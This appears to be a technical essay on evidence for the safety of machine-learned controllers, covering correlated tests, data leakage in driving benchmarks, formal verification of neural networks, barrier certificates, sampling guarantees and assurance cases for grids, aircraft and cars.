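With 5% doubt, confidence peaks at about 38,000 passes and then falls, even though the controller never fails. A controller that fails independently on one test in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 in a row. As a perfect run grows, it therefore looks less like the result of a good but imperfect controller and more like the result of tests that would never have shown a failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same rise and fall for assessors who start with a complete prior distribution.

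A fault-free controller passes any number of tests with certainty, so a long run cannot count against it. As *n* grows, only two explanations remain, a perfect controller and one whose outcomes never change. Confidence approaches

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-b)\varphi} = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.9999 \times 0.05} \approx 93.3\% .$$

More passed tests cannot raise it further. Salako and Zhao think simple reactor protection software could plausibly be free of faults, but not self-driving cars that rely on machine learning. Most learned controllers are more like the self-driving cars.

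Even a tiny doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion an assessor can draw from them. In one example, a system that cannot be fault-free has passed 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10^-5. A 0.35% doubt raises this limit to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

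λ = 1 means that a car that makes one mistake will never act correctly again, which is an absurd belief about most controllers. Salako and Muhammad reply that an assessor need not hold this worst-case belief, and that it is enough that the stated evidence doesn't rule it out. They also tried a more detailed model that separates false alarms from missed dangers, and confidence still fell towards zero.

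The extreme value also represents some ordinary mistakes. The tests may all have been easy, or the program that checks the answers may be broken and report every failure as a pass. Either mistake would let a bad controller pass every test, however many were run. A tester can investigate both, for instance by giving the checking program recorded failures to see whether it flags them.

Confidence can fall with much less clustering than λ = 1. A controller with failure probability *b* and bursts averaging *B* tests starts a burst about once in *B*/*b* tests. If bursts start less than once in 1/ε tests, the bad controller is more likely than the good one to get through a long run without failing. With *b* ten times ε, as in the table, bursts must average more than ten tests for this to happen. Such bursts are plausible if each test is a single reading, since ten readings last about a second.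 If each test is a separate encounter with another aircraft, they need a lasting cause, such as dirt on a lens.

The result is pessimistic mainly because it assumes that only the bad controller's failures cluster. If both controllers failed in bursts of the same length, the good one would start them one-tenth as often, and a long failure-free run would favour it. An assessor who can justify assuming equal burst lengths, or a limit on burst length, has no reason to worry that a long run of passes favours the bad controller.

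Oddly, a few failures can help. If a controller fails once and then passes hundreds of thousands of tests, λ cannot be 1, and the guaranteed confidence can eventually approach certainty. But this takes considerable extra testing, which doesn't help if the assessor started out too doubtful. When all the failures are isolated and the initial doubt φ is at least θ, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however many passes follow.

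### Making the tests less alike

The most direct remedy is to restart the system for every test, with its memory cleared and a newly drawn starting state. But the starting states must be representative too. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a telephone exchange, whose internal state depends on thousands of earlier calls. Running it under load for a while may be the easiest way to reach a realistic state. Similarly, a tester of a grid controller could start from states saved during normal operation.

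Another remedy is to count a whole journey or mission as one test. With bursts averaging 100 readings, the controller described earlier fails on about 1% of its 10,000-reading journeys. Ruling out a failure rate that high takes 299 journeys without a failure, which is again about 3 million readings. The amount of driving is the same, but the tester no longer has to know λ.

If journeys are too long to restart, the tester can take readings far apart. At λ = 0.99, readings 500 steps apart have a correlation below 1%, and about 30,000 of them are enough. This takes 15 million steps, five times as many as the tester would need if every reading were checked. Spacing therefore saves effort only when checking an answer takes more effort than running the system, for example when an analyst has to label each one.

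Some causes last for a whole day or affect a whole route, so no gap within one drive removes them. If any two of *m* readings from the same day have correlation *c*, then for estimating a failure rate they count as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent readings, which never exceeds 1/*c*. With *c* = 0.1, a thousand readings from one day count as 9.9, and a million count as 10. A hundred readings from each of ten unrelated days count as 92. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar warning about running a few long missions, since all of them may happen to be of the easy kind.

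### Test scenes next to training scenes

Tests that resemble the training data cause a different problem. If a developer shuffles the frames of a driving video and sets aside every fifth one for testing, nearly every test frame has an almost identical neighbour in the training set, so a network can do well by memorizing the training frames. This is called data leakage, and *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites advice to separate the two sets in space and time.

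Keeping each drive entirely in either the training set or the test set is not enough if several drives use the same road. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. They found that 89.6% of its test scenes lay within four metres of a training scene. They divided the benchmark's four cities into separate training and test areas, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They then trained each model separately on the old and new splits.

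The comparison used 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on, although the first version had often trained on other drives through the same places. The score, out of 100, falls for collisions, near-collisions, leaving the road and slow progress.

| Model | Score, old division | Score, new division | Scenes scoring zero, old | Scenes scoring zero, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
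| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Model without sensors | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

Average scores fell by a few points, but complete failures roughly doubled for two of the models, which matters more for a safety claim. The model without sensors cannot recognise a place, so its small drop in score is a rough estimate of how much other differences between the training sets contribute.

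Most of the loss occurred in places where a training drive had passed. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points in those places and 0.7 elsewhere. Models trained on the old division also predicted roads that no camera could see. Poh and colleagues calculated their error ranges by resampling whole drives instead of individual scenes, because scenes from the same drive are correlated.

The evidence is mixed. An earlier experiment removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and found no drop in a test that included artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with the other two camera-based models, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one elsewhere. They did not test whether the drop also appears in re-rendered scenes. Remembering roads also helps a taxi that will only ever drive on them, but the old division is misleading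 as evidence about new streets, or about familiar streets after roadworks.

Developers can check for leakage without knowing its source. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) does this by copying some test images into the training set. Copying 10% to 20% of them raises the test score sharply if the two sets were properly separate, but the score never rose by more than 5% when the sets already leaked. By this test, the widely used driving dataset KITTI appears to leak.

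### When correlated data is nearly as good for learning

Correlation between examples can reduce the value of data much less in training than in testing. A traditional estimate of the effective number of examples divides the actual number by the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps until the system's state barely depends on where it started. For some training tasks, this estimate is far too low.

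Suppose a temperature follows

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + w_t,$$

where *a* is 0.99 and *w* is fresh random noise at each step. Ten thousand successive readings estimate the average temperature only as well as about 50 independent ones. But the same readings estimate *a* with a standard error of about √((1 − *a*²)/10,000), or 0.0014, which is what 10,000 independent examples from the same range of temperatures would give. The temperatures resemble one another, but the noise does not, so every step provides a new equation for *a*.

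Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, proved a more general result for fitting linear functions. Take *m* separate trajectories of *T* steps each, with *d* inputs. Once *m* is at least roughly *d*, the worst-case error is proportional to

$$\frac{d}{mT},$$

the same as for *mT* independent examples, provided that the trajectories vary enough in every direction. The system does not have to forget its past, because each restart provides a fresh beginning. With 20 inputs, about 20 trajectories of 1,000 steps can thus be worth 20,000 independent examples. With only five trajectories, the worst-case error can be about four times that of the same number of independent examples.

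A single trajectory can also be enough if the effect of the system's past states fades over time. Tu and colleagues cite a result for linear functions in which the error matches that of independent data once the trajectory is longer than about *d* mixing times. For nonlinear systems, *Non-asymptotic and Accurate Learning of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2020) shows that samples taken far enough apart in one trajectory behave almost like samples from separate trajectories. If the effect of the starting state never fades, one trajectory is generally not enough, however long it is.

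## Can mathematical proof take the place of tests?

A test checks one input or one run, so even a billion passed tests leave inputs between them unchecked. A proof covers every input in a region at once, such as every encounter in which another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. It requires no operational profile or independent tests, and it covers rare inputs in the region as fully as common ones.

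Neural networks suit this kind of analysis because they compute their outputs with fixed arithmetic. Most verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, handle networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which of the two each ReLU does, the network becomes a linear formula, and finding its largest value over a region is routine.

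### A proof about two altimeters

Suppose a small network reads two altimeters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes how much they disagree:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) .$$

The designer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The quickest approach is to track the range of each number through the network. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the method ignores that the two ReLUs cannot both be large.

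We can solve the problem by splitting it into two cases. If the first altimeter reads at least as high as the second, the second ReLU outputs zero and *y* is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If the second reads higher, the first ReLU outputs zero and *y* is *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. These two calculations cover all of the infinitely many possible pairs of readings.

A better bound avoids the split. If the input *z* of a ReLU lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, the output never rises above the straight line that joins its two end values:

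$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l} .$$

With *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, the two ReLUs are at most (*z* + 1)/2 and (1 − *z*)/2. These bounds add up to 1.

The strongest verifiers alternate between bounding and splitting. If a bound is too weak to show whether the property holds, the program splits one ReLU, or the range of one input, into two cases and bounds each case. The search ends when the program has proved the property in every case or found a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

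### Why a proof can take exponentially long

If *n* ReLUs can each be either active or inactive within the region, there are up to 2^*n* cases, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these either-or choices as the reason early verifiers could handle only very small networks.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to postpone splitting ReLUs into cases. The program temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a ReLU only if the repairs do not resolve the inconsistency, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many ReLUs never need to be split.

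This made it possible to verify networks about ten times larger than before, including a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. The researchers checked ten properties. One of them requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. The ten properties are also far from a complete description of good advice, and proving them gives no assurance about requirements that were not specified.

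No verifier is likely to be fast on every network. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verification is NP-complete, and every known method for solving NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. One set of test problems for verifiers turns logic puzzles with up to 100 yes/no variables into networks with one input per variable, built so that a certain output is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

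### Few inputs or few neurons?

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems (94%), finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each.

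The problems differ widely in the number of inputs and the size of the network:

| Network | Inputs that vary | Adjustable parameters | Region that a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | The whole input square |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | Broad ranges of encounters |
| Image generator with a distance estimator | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | Small ranges around one setting |
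| Photograph classifier, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to one photograph |
| VGGNet-16, a large photograph classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of the pixel values in one photograph |

A large network with few inputs is much easier to analyse than its number of neurons suggests. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so three ReLUs can never show all eight of their on/off patterns. For one layer of *N* ReLUs and *d* inputs, the number of patterns is at most

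$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N}{i} .$$

A single layer of 300 ReLUs with five inputs has at most about 2 × 10^10 activation patterns, far fewer than the 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) that can occur with 300 inputs. Further layers add patterns, but for a fixed number of inputs and layers, the count still grows only as a power of the number of ReLUs. In the worst case, the number of inputs therefore determines how fast the number of patterns a proof may have to check grows with the size of the network.

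Proofs for networks with thousands of inputs succeed because they cover tiny regions, in which most ReLUs cannot switch on or off. One set of problems allows each of the 3,072 values in a photograph to move up or down by as much as 1/255 of its range. Covering all possible images with cubes of that size would take about 10^6,468 proofs. Another set concerns a robot's camera and gives a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre as an example.

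Even these local proofs often fail. In one experiment, a network trained to resist small changes to its input classified 83.5% of photographs correctly. The verifier proved that the answer was correct and stable for only 66.0%, and it reached its 1,000-second limit on another 6.6%.

### Faults in the proof itself

Verifiers are programs, and they contain faults too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and an early prototype gave 955. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

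Rounding also casts doubt on proofs. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but a computer on an aircraft rounds each result, and different computers may round differently. If the property is proved by only a tiny margin, the network on the aircraft could still violate it. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring each verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, which would help with faulty verifiers.

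### A proof about the power grid

The competition also includes networks for electricity grids, with 22 to 402 inputs and 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. They are predictors rather than controllers, and estimate the solution to optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits.

The verifier starts from a known pattern of demand and has to prove that, for every pattern close to it, the predicted settings never break one of four kinds of rule by more than a set tolerance. The power flowing into and out of each bus must balance, lines must not be overloaded, and generators and voltages must stay within their ranges.

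Such a proof would help an operator who wants to replace a slow calculation with a fast network. But it covers only demand near the chosen pattern, and the designers acknowledge that their variations do not exactly follow physical laws. It also contains no time steps, so it does not show how the grid behaves while generators move to their new settings.

### Following the system through time

A proof about a controller has to include the system it steers, because each command changes the next readings. One approach is to compute reachable sets. A program starts with all the possible initial states and finds a set that contains every command the network could give from them. It then finds a set that contains every possible state one step later, and repeats both steps until the end of the run. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, every run is safe. To keep the shapes simple, the program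 has to make each set slightly larger than the true one, and the excess can grow at every step until the sets are too large to prove safety.

Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on twelve control problems, none of which involved a power grid. No controller had more than 12 inputs or more than about a thousand neurons.

The largest system for which a tool proved the property is a quadrotor drone with twelve state variables. The property is that the drone settles at the right height within five seconds if it starts level and not rotating, with positions and speeds within 0.4 units of zero. One tool proved this in 33 seconds. Another divided the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. A third succeeded only after narrowing the range of each of the six starting positions and speeds by a factor of 100, which left a trillionth of the original volume of starting states.

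Controllers that issue commands frequently are harder to verify. One that balances a pole on a cart issues a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in ten seconds. The only tool reported to have verified it did so with starting ranges cut to 40% of their original width, which left 2.6% of the original volume. Training a controller on whole sets of states instead of single points can make verification faster. For a robot that steers around an obstacle, the same tool took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained this way and 412 seconds to verify an ordinary one.

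The result also depends on how everything outside the network is modelled. In one vertical collision-avoidance problem, an aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below. If the pilot always responds to the advice with the middle permitted acceleration, the tools prove that the gap stays above 100 feet for ten seconds at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second. If the pilot always picks the most dangerous permitted acceleration, the tools prove this only at 19.5 feet per second. At faster descents, they find runs that violate the limit.

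A small difference between models can change the result. In one pendulum problem, three tools modeled the controller as updating its command every 0.05 seconds, as the problem specifies, and proved it safe. The fourth modeled continuous updates and found a violation.

### Hamilton-Jacobi analysis

Reachable sets show what happens from a chosen set of starting states. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis instead finds all the states from which the system stays safe. It assigns each state *x* a value *V*(*x*), the worst safety margin that the system will ever have if it starts there. In a simplified version with separate time steps, the value satisfies

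$$V(x) = \min\Bigl\{\, m(x),\; \min_{w} V\bigl(f(x,w)\bigr) \Bigr\},$$

where *m*(*x*) is the margin now, *w* is a disturbance and *f*(*x*, *w*) is the next state. The program starts with *V* = *m* and applies the formula at every point of a grid until the values stop changing. The system is safe from every state where *V* is not negative, apart from errors between grid points.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of regions does in region coverage. With 100 points per variable and eight bytes per point, a grid over three variables takes eight megabytes, one over six takes eight terabytes, and one over the quadrotor's twelve would take eight trillion terabytes.

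According to Geng and colleagues, replacing the grid with a neural network can extend the method to tens of state variables. But the network's answer is only an approximation and needs its own check. In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026) combine a small inner region that they prove safe with a larger learned region that they test on samples. They worked with hand-designed controllers that follow a path. For a vehicle with four state variables, the combined region covered 72.0% of the states that actually lead to a circular path and 83.4% of those that lead to a wave-shaped one. For a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, it covered 19.1%.

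### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety for unlimited time without following the system at all. It is a function *h* that is zero or positive at every safe state and negative at every unsafe one. If, for some number γ between 0 and 1, every safe state *x* and every possible disturbance *w* satisfy

$$h\bigl(f(x,w)\bigr) \ge \gamma\, h(x),$$

then *h* can never turn negative, so the system can never cross from safe to unsafe.

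For example, let *x* be the difference between a tank's temperature and its target. The controller removes a tenth of the difference at each step, while disturbances add or subtract up to 0.05 degrees. The safe range is one degree either way, and the certificate is *h* = 1 − |*x*|. After one step, the new |*x*| is at most 0.9|*x*| + 0.05, so the new *h* is at least 0.95 − 0.9|*x*|. This is more than 0.9*h*, so *h* never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. This proves that every run that starts in the safe range stays there, however long it lasts.

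For a neural controller, *h* is often a neural network too, and a verifier has to check the condition over the whole state space, not just near a few examples. The competition includes such problems for nine control tasks, but the tasks have only two to six state variables.

In a related set of problems, a controller should always bring a drone back to rest. To make the proof easier, these problems replace the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that imitates them. The proof then applies to the imitation, and extending it to the real drone would require a bound on the difference between the imitation and the drone's actual motion.

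These proofs also assume that the controller receives the system's true state. If a speed sensor is stuck, the controller acts on the wrong speed, and the proof no longer applies unless its model included that fault. A camera image is even further from the true state, which is why Geng and colleagues replace camera-based controllers with ones that read the state directly.

### Guarantees from samples

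When a complete proof is not feasible, engineers can check the conditions at random samples and accept a small probability of error, as in provable probabilistic safety. The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi introduced in 2006, gives the number of samples needed when engineers also use those samples to choose the design.

Suppose an engineer wants the shortest following distance that is long enough in nearly all situations. The engineer samples *n* situations, works out the distance each one requires and takes the largest. A single sample determines the answer, and the others act as tests that the answer has passed. A design with *m* adjustable numbers depends on at most *m* samples in the same way, provided that the problem is convex, which requires any blend of two acceptable designs to be acceptable too. With confidence 1 − β, the chosen design fails in at most a share ε of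 situations if

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + m\right).$$

For ε = 10^-4 and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 80,000 samples for one adjustable number and about 2.1 million for 100. It does not depend on the number of inputs. The bound does not cover a neural network's weights, because it requires a convex problem and training a network is not convex.

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses the scenario approach to find barrier certificates for systems whose equations are unknown. The method records pairs of states, one before and one after a time step, and searches for a polynomial *h* that satisfies the barrier condition on every pair. In the paper's experiments, a successful search guarantees with 99.9999% confidence that at least 95% of the safe states have at least a 95%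 chance of leading to another safe state one step later.

The proof does not cover the other 5% of safe states. These may be dangerous, and the next step may lead into one of them. Each guarantee covers only one step, so it does not guarantee that a whole journey will be safe.

Wu and colleagues describe the number of samples as independent of the number of state variables, since their formula contains only *m*. But *m* is the number of coefficients in the polynomial, and their sample sizes show that it doubled with every added state variable:

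| State variables | Coefficients | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15,053 |
| 4 | 16 | 24,653 |
| 7 | 128 | 114,253 |
| 20, if the pattern continues | 1,048,576 | 839 million |

Plain random testing gives the same guarantee with less effort. If 5,520 random one-step tests all end in a safe state, we can conclude with the same near certainty that the overall chance of leaving the safe set is below 0.25%. At most 5% of the states can then have a failure chance above 5%, because otherwise the overall chance would exceed 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. This reasoning holds for any number of state variables. A certificate for only 95% of states therefore adds little, unless it helps someone find a complete proof.

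One of their examples shows that a complete proof can catch failures that simulation misses. They simulated a billion single steps from random safe states, and every one ended in a safe state. Yet a disturbance can push this system out of the safe set, though only if it is more than about four standard deviations from its average and strikes when the system is close to the edge of the set. No certificate covering every disturbance therefore exists.

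### Mapping the inputs that lead to a given command

An ordinary verifier determines whether a bad input exists, but not how many there are. The preimage of a command is the set of all inputs that produce it. Computing a preimage exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, which is generally harder than finding one.

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) uses boxes to approximate the set of inputs that produce a wanted command. The program runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains decision trees to divide the input space into boxes that seem to contain only that command. It then retests each box with fresh inputs. If 1,379 inputs produce no errors, we can be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of the box is correct, however many dimensions the input space has. This follows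 from the same reasoning as the 3/*p* rule.

On a reinforcement learning task called Dubinsrejoin, the method covered an estimated 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. An earlier method, which guarantees every box, covered 79% with 1,002 boxes in 656 seconds.

The guarantee that the boxes cover enough of the preimage does depend on dimension. If the preimage consists of blocks that are each at least *k* of the smallest boxes wide, the guaranteed share for *d* inputs is

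$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^{d} .$$

With *k* = 10, that is 33% for five inputs and 0.1% for thirty. The theorem also requires far more training samples than the experiments used: five inputs would take about 46 billion at the same settings. Marzari and colleagues therefore estimate the coverage from new random inputs instead.

In artificial tests with up to 30 inputs, the measured coverage stayed above 75% and the error below 5%. This is encouraging, but the method can work this well only where a few inputs at a time determine the command. The trees make at most five splits on the way to a box, so each box restricts at most five inputs and, in the largest tests, leaves at least 25 of the 30 free.

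The 0.5% of each box that may be wrong is measured by volume, not by how often real demands fall there. Like region coverage, it therefore does not limit how often the controller fails in service.

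## How does an assurance case turn test results into a safety argument?

Passed tests are evidence of how the controller behaves under the tested conditions. The safety of the whole plant also depends on its sensors, its other protection systems, and whether the engineers thought of every condition it will meet. An assurance case brings the test results and these other factors together to argue that the plant is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three building blocks. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers split a broad claim into narrower ones until they have evidence for each.

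### A small case for a grid controller

Suppose a grid operator wants a neural network to restore the voltage after a power line fails. A conventional relay disconnects part of the grid if the voltage stays outside its limits for too long. A demand is one line failure, and the system fails if neither the network nor the relay protects the equipment. The top claim is that this happens on at most one demand in a million. It could rest on five narrower claims:

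| Claim | Evidence | What coverage has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD includes every line failure and grid state that the network will face | Hazard analysis, fault records | No relevant condition is missing |
| The training and test data match the ODD | Counts of examples by fault, load and weather | Which combinations have no data, and why that is acceptable |
| The network fails on at most one demand in 1,000 | About 3,000 random simulated line failures, all passed | The tests have the same mix of situations as real use |
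| The relay fails on at most one demand in 1,000 | Maintenance records, regular tests | The tests include voltages that a failing network could cause |
| The network and the relay fail independently | Wiring diagrams, analysis of common causes | The analysis includes everything the two share |

If all five claims hold, the system's failure probability is at most 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6. By the 3/*p* rule, the network needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. Without the relay, it would need about 3 million.

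The first claim affects most of the others. If the engineers overlook a kind of fault when they write the ODD, the data and the random tests will lack it too, and passing any number of those tests won't show that the controller can handle it.

### What AMLAS asks of test data

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), published by the University of York, describes how to build an assurance case for a learned component in six stages: safety scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car that brakes for pedestrians and reports that the process yields 34 pieces of evidence.

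Developers have to write requirements for their data to be relevant to the place of use, complete over the ODD, accurate, and suitably balanced between different kinds of example. For the grid controller, recordings from a grid with different equipment might not be relevant, and recordings without storms would be incomplete.

Completeness is a form of region coverage. The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a network that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Developers should find the combinations with no data, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, and explain why those gaps are acceptable. The guidance says that most practical systems cannot have data for every combination, and it leaves developers to justify how much is enough.

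AMLAS also calls for three separate datasets. Developers train networks on the first and compare them on the second. They never see the third, the verification data, because they could otherwise train a network to pass those cases without fixing the underlying weakness. The people who collect the verification data try to make the network fail by looking for realistic but difficult combinations that ordinary data rarely contain, such as fog, rain and ice with an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road.

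Because these data are deliberately difficult, a case that includes a failure rate also needs a second, representative set of tests.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted AMLAS to controllers that learn by trial and error. These controllers generate their own training data, so plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three datasets. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it while they build the controller. The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that reads 48 range sensors. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. The verification team ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle:

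| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle missed two of its three requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans. The random trials are also weaker evidence than they appear. A 60.8% success rate in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 56.5% to 65%, and an average of 15.5 steps doesn't show that every mission stayed within 20.

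The 57.6% success rate in the second column, for missions that start close to the obstacle, contradicts a claim that the vehicle meets its requirements everywhere in the ODD. A claim about the average mission could still hold, because few missions start that close.

### Dividing a safety target between components

Engineers often use a fault tree to split a system target into component targets. The tree traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. If either of two failures is enough to cause the accident, their probabilities roughly add. If both have to happen, the probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent.

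In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues drew such a tree for an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. They first went through the data that each component passes to the next and asked what would happen if it were wrong, late or missing. One branch starts with a misidentified object and ends with the robot too close to the equipment it is inspecting. They suggest deriving the target for the whole robot from the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but warn that there may be too little data on human performance.

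Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, work through an allocation in numbers, which they simplified for illustration. BMW used their framework for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away from the road. In the example, the car in front steers around a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane. This happens about once in 50 hours of driving. If the automated car does not react, it hits the vehicle, and one in ten of these collisions causes an injury of a certain severity. The developers allow one such injury in a billion hours, so the probability that the car fails to react can be at most

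$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

Werling and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2 million trials without a failure, based on the average failure probability that remains plausible after the trials. The stricter 3/*p* rule gives 6 million. The event is too rare to observe that many times, and staging it that often on a test track would take too long.

Their solution is to use three detection channels, based on a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car brakes if at least two of them signal it to. Suppose the camera, radar and lidar each encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them, respectively. Their estimated failure probabilities are then 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake only if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 1.1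 × 10^-5. Supporting that figure by testing the combined system would take about 100,000 encounters, 100 times as many.

The same reasoning gives the number of tests needed for the blocked lane. With three equally good channels, each could fail about once in 2,450 occasions. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 7,300 passes per channel, and the same set of encounters can test all three.

An allocation can also show that no tests are necessary. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falling between the car and the one in front would cause a severe injury about 6 times in 10 billion hours, even if the car never reacted. They accept that risk and set no safety requirement for it.

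### When the parts fail together

In the grid example, suppose the network and the relay read the same voltage sensor, and the sensor is stuck at a normal value on one demand in 10,000. Neither acts on those demands, so the system fails at least 100 times as often as the target allows. Yet both component claims could be true, because one failure in 10,000 is well within the limit of one in 1,000. The network's 3,000 random tests would have a 74% chance of never including a stuck sensor.

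If even 1% of the relay's failures have a cause that also disables the network, both fail together on one demand in 100,000, which is ten times the target. Random tests of the whole system could reveal this, but showing that the rate of joint failures stays below one in a million would again take about 3 million tests. The evidence for independence therefore has to come mainly from the design, such as a separate sensor, power supply and wiring for the relay.

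Separate pieces of equipment can still fail together because they share an environment. Suppose heavy rain falls during 1% of a car's encounters with pedestrians. Each of the car's three sensors misses 10% of pedestrians in heavy rain and none in dry weather, so each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. If the misses were independent, two or more sensors would miss the same pedestrian in about 3 encounters per million. The actual rate would be 280 per million, because every miss happens in heavy rain.

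Werling and colleagues deal with shared causes in several ways. They train the three channels on separate datasets, and they include rain in the risk model as a common cause that both shortens detection distances and makes the road slippery. They also keep a factor in the model if it affects several sensors, even when its effect on each is small.

Finding these factors depends partly on coverage. In an artificial example with a known answer, Werling and colleagues compare two ways of testing four factors. Changing one factor at a time in 100 trials did not show that the angle of the stopped vehicle mattered, because the angle had no effect at the low speed used in those trials. Spreading 96 trials over all 16 combinations of high and low values showed that the angle mattered and that its effect depended on speed.

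### Monitors, fallbacks and smaller claims

A monitor that switches to a fallback, like the one on the taxiing aircraft, allows the learned controller a higher failure rate. If the monitor catches a share *d* of the controller's failures and the fallback then works with probability *b*, the system's failure probability is

$$p_{\text{system}} = p\,(1 - d\,b),$$

where *p* is the controller's own failure probability. With *d* = 90% and *b* = 99%, a system target of 10^-4 allows the controller to fail on about 9 demands in 10,000. The controller then needs 3,300 tests instead of 30,000.

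But the developer also has to show that the monitor catches 90% of failures. To show this with 95% confidence, the monitor must catch 29 failures in a row. A controller that fails on 9 demands in 10,000 produces 29 failures in about 32,000 random tests, and the monitor was supposed to save about that many tests. The developer can cause failures deliberately, but the monitor may catch those more easily than the ones that occur in service.

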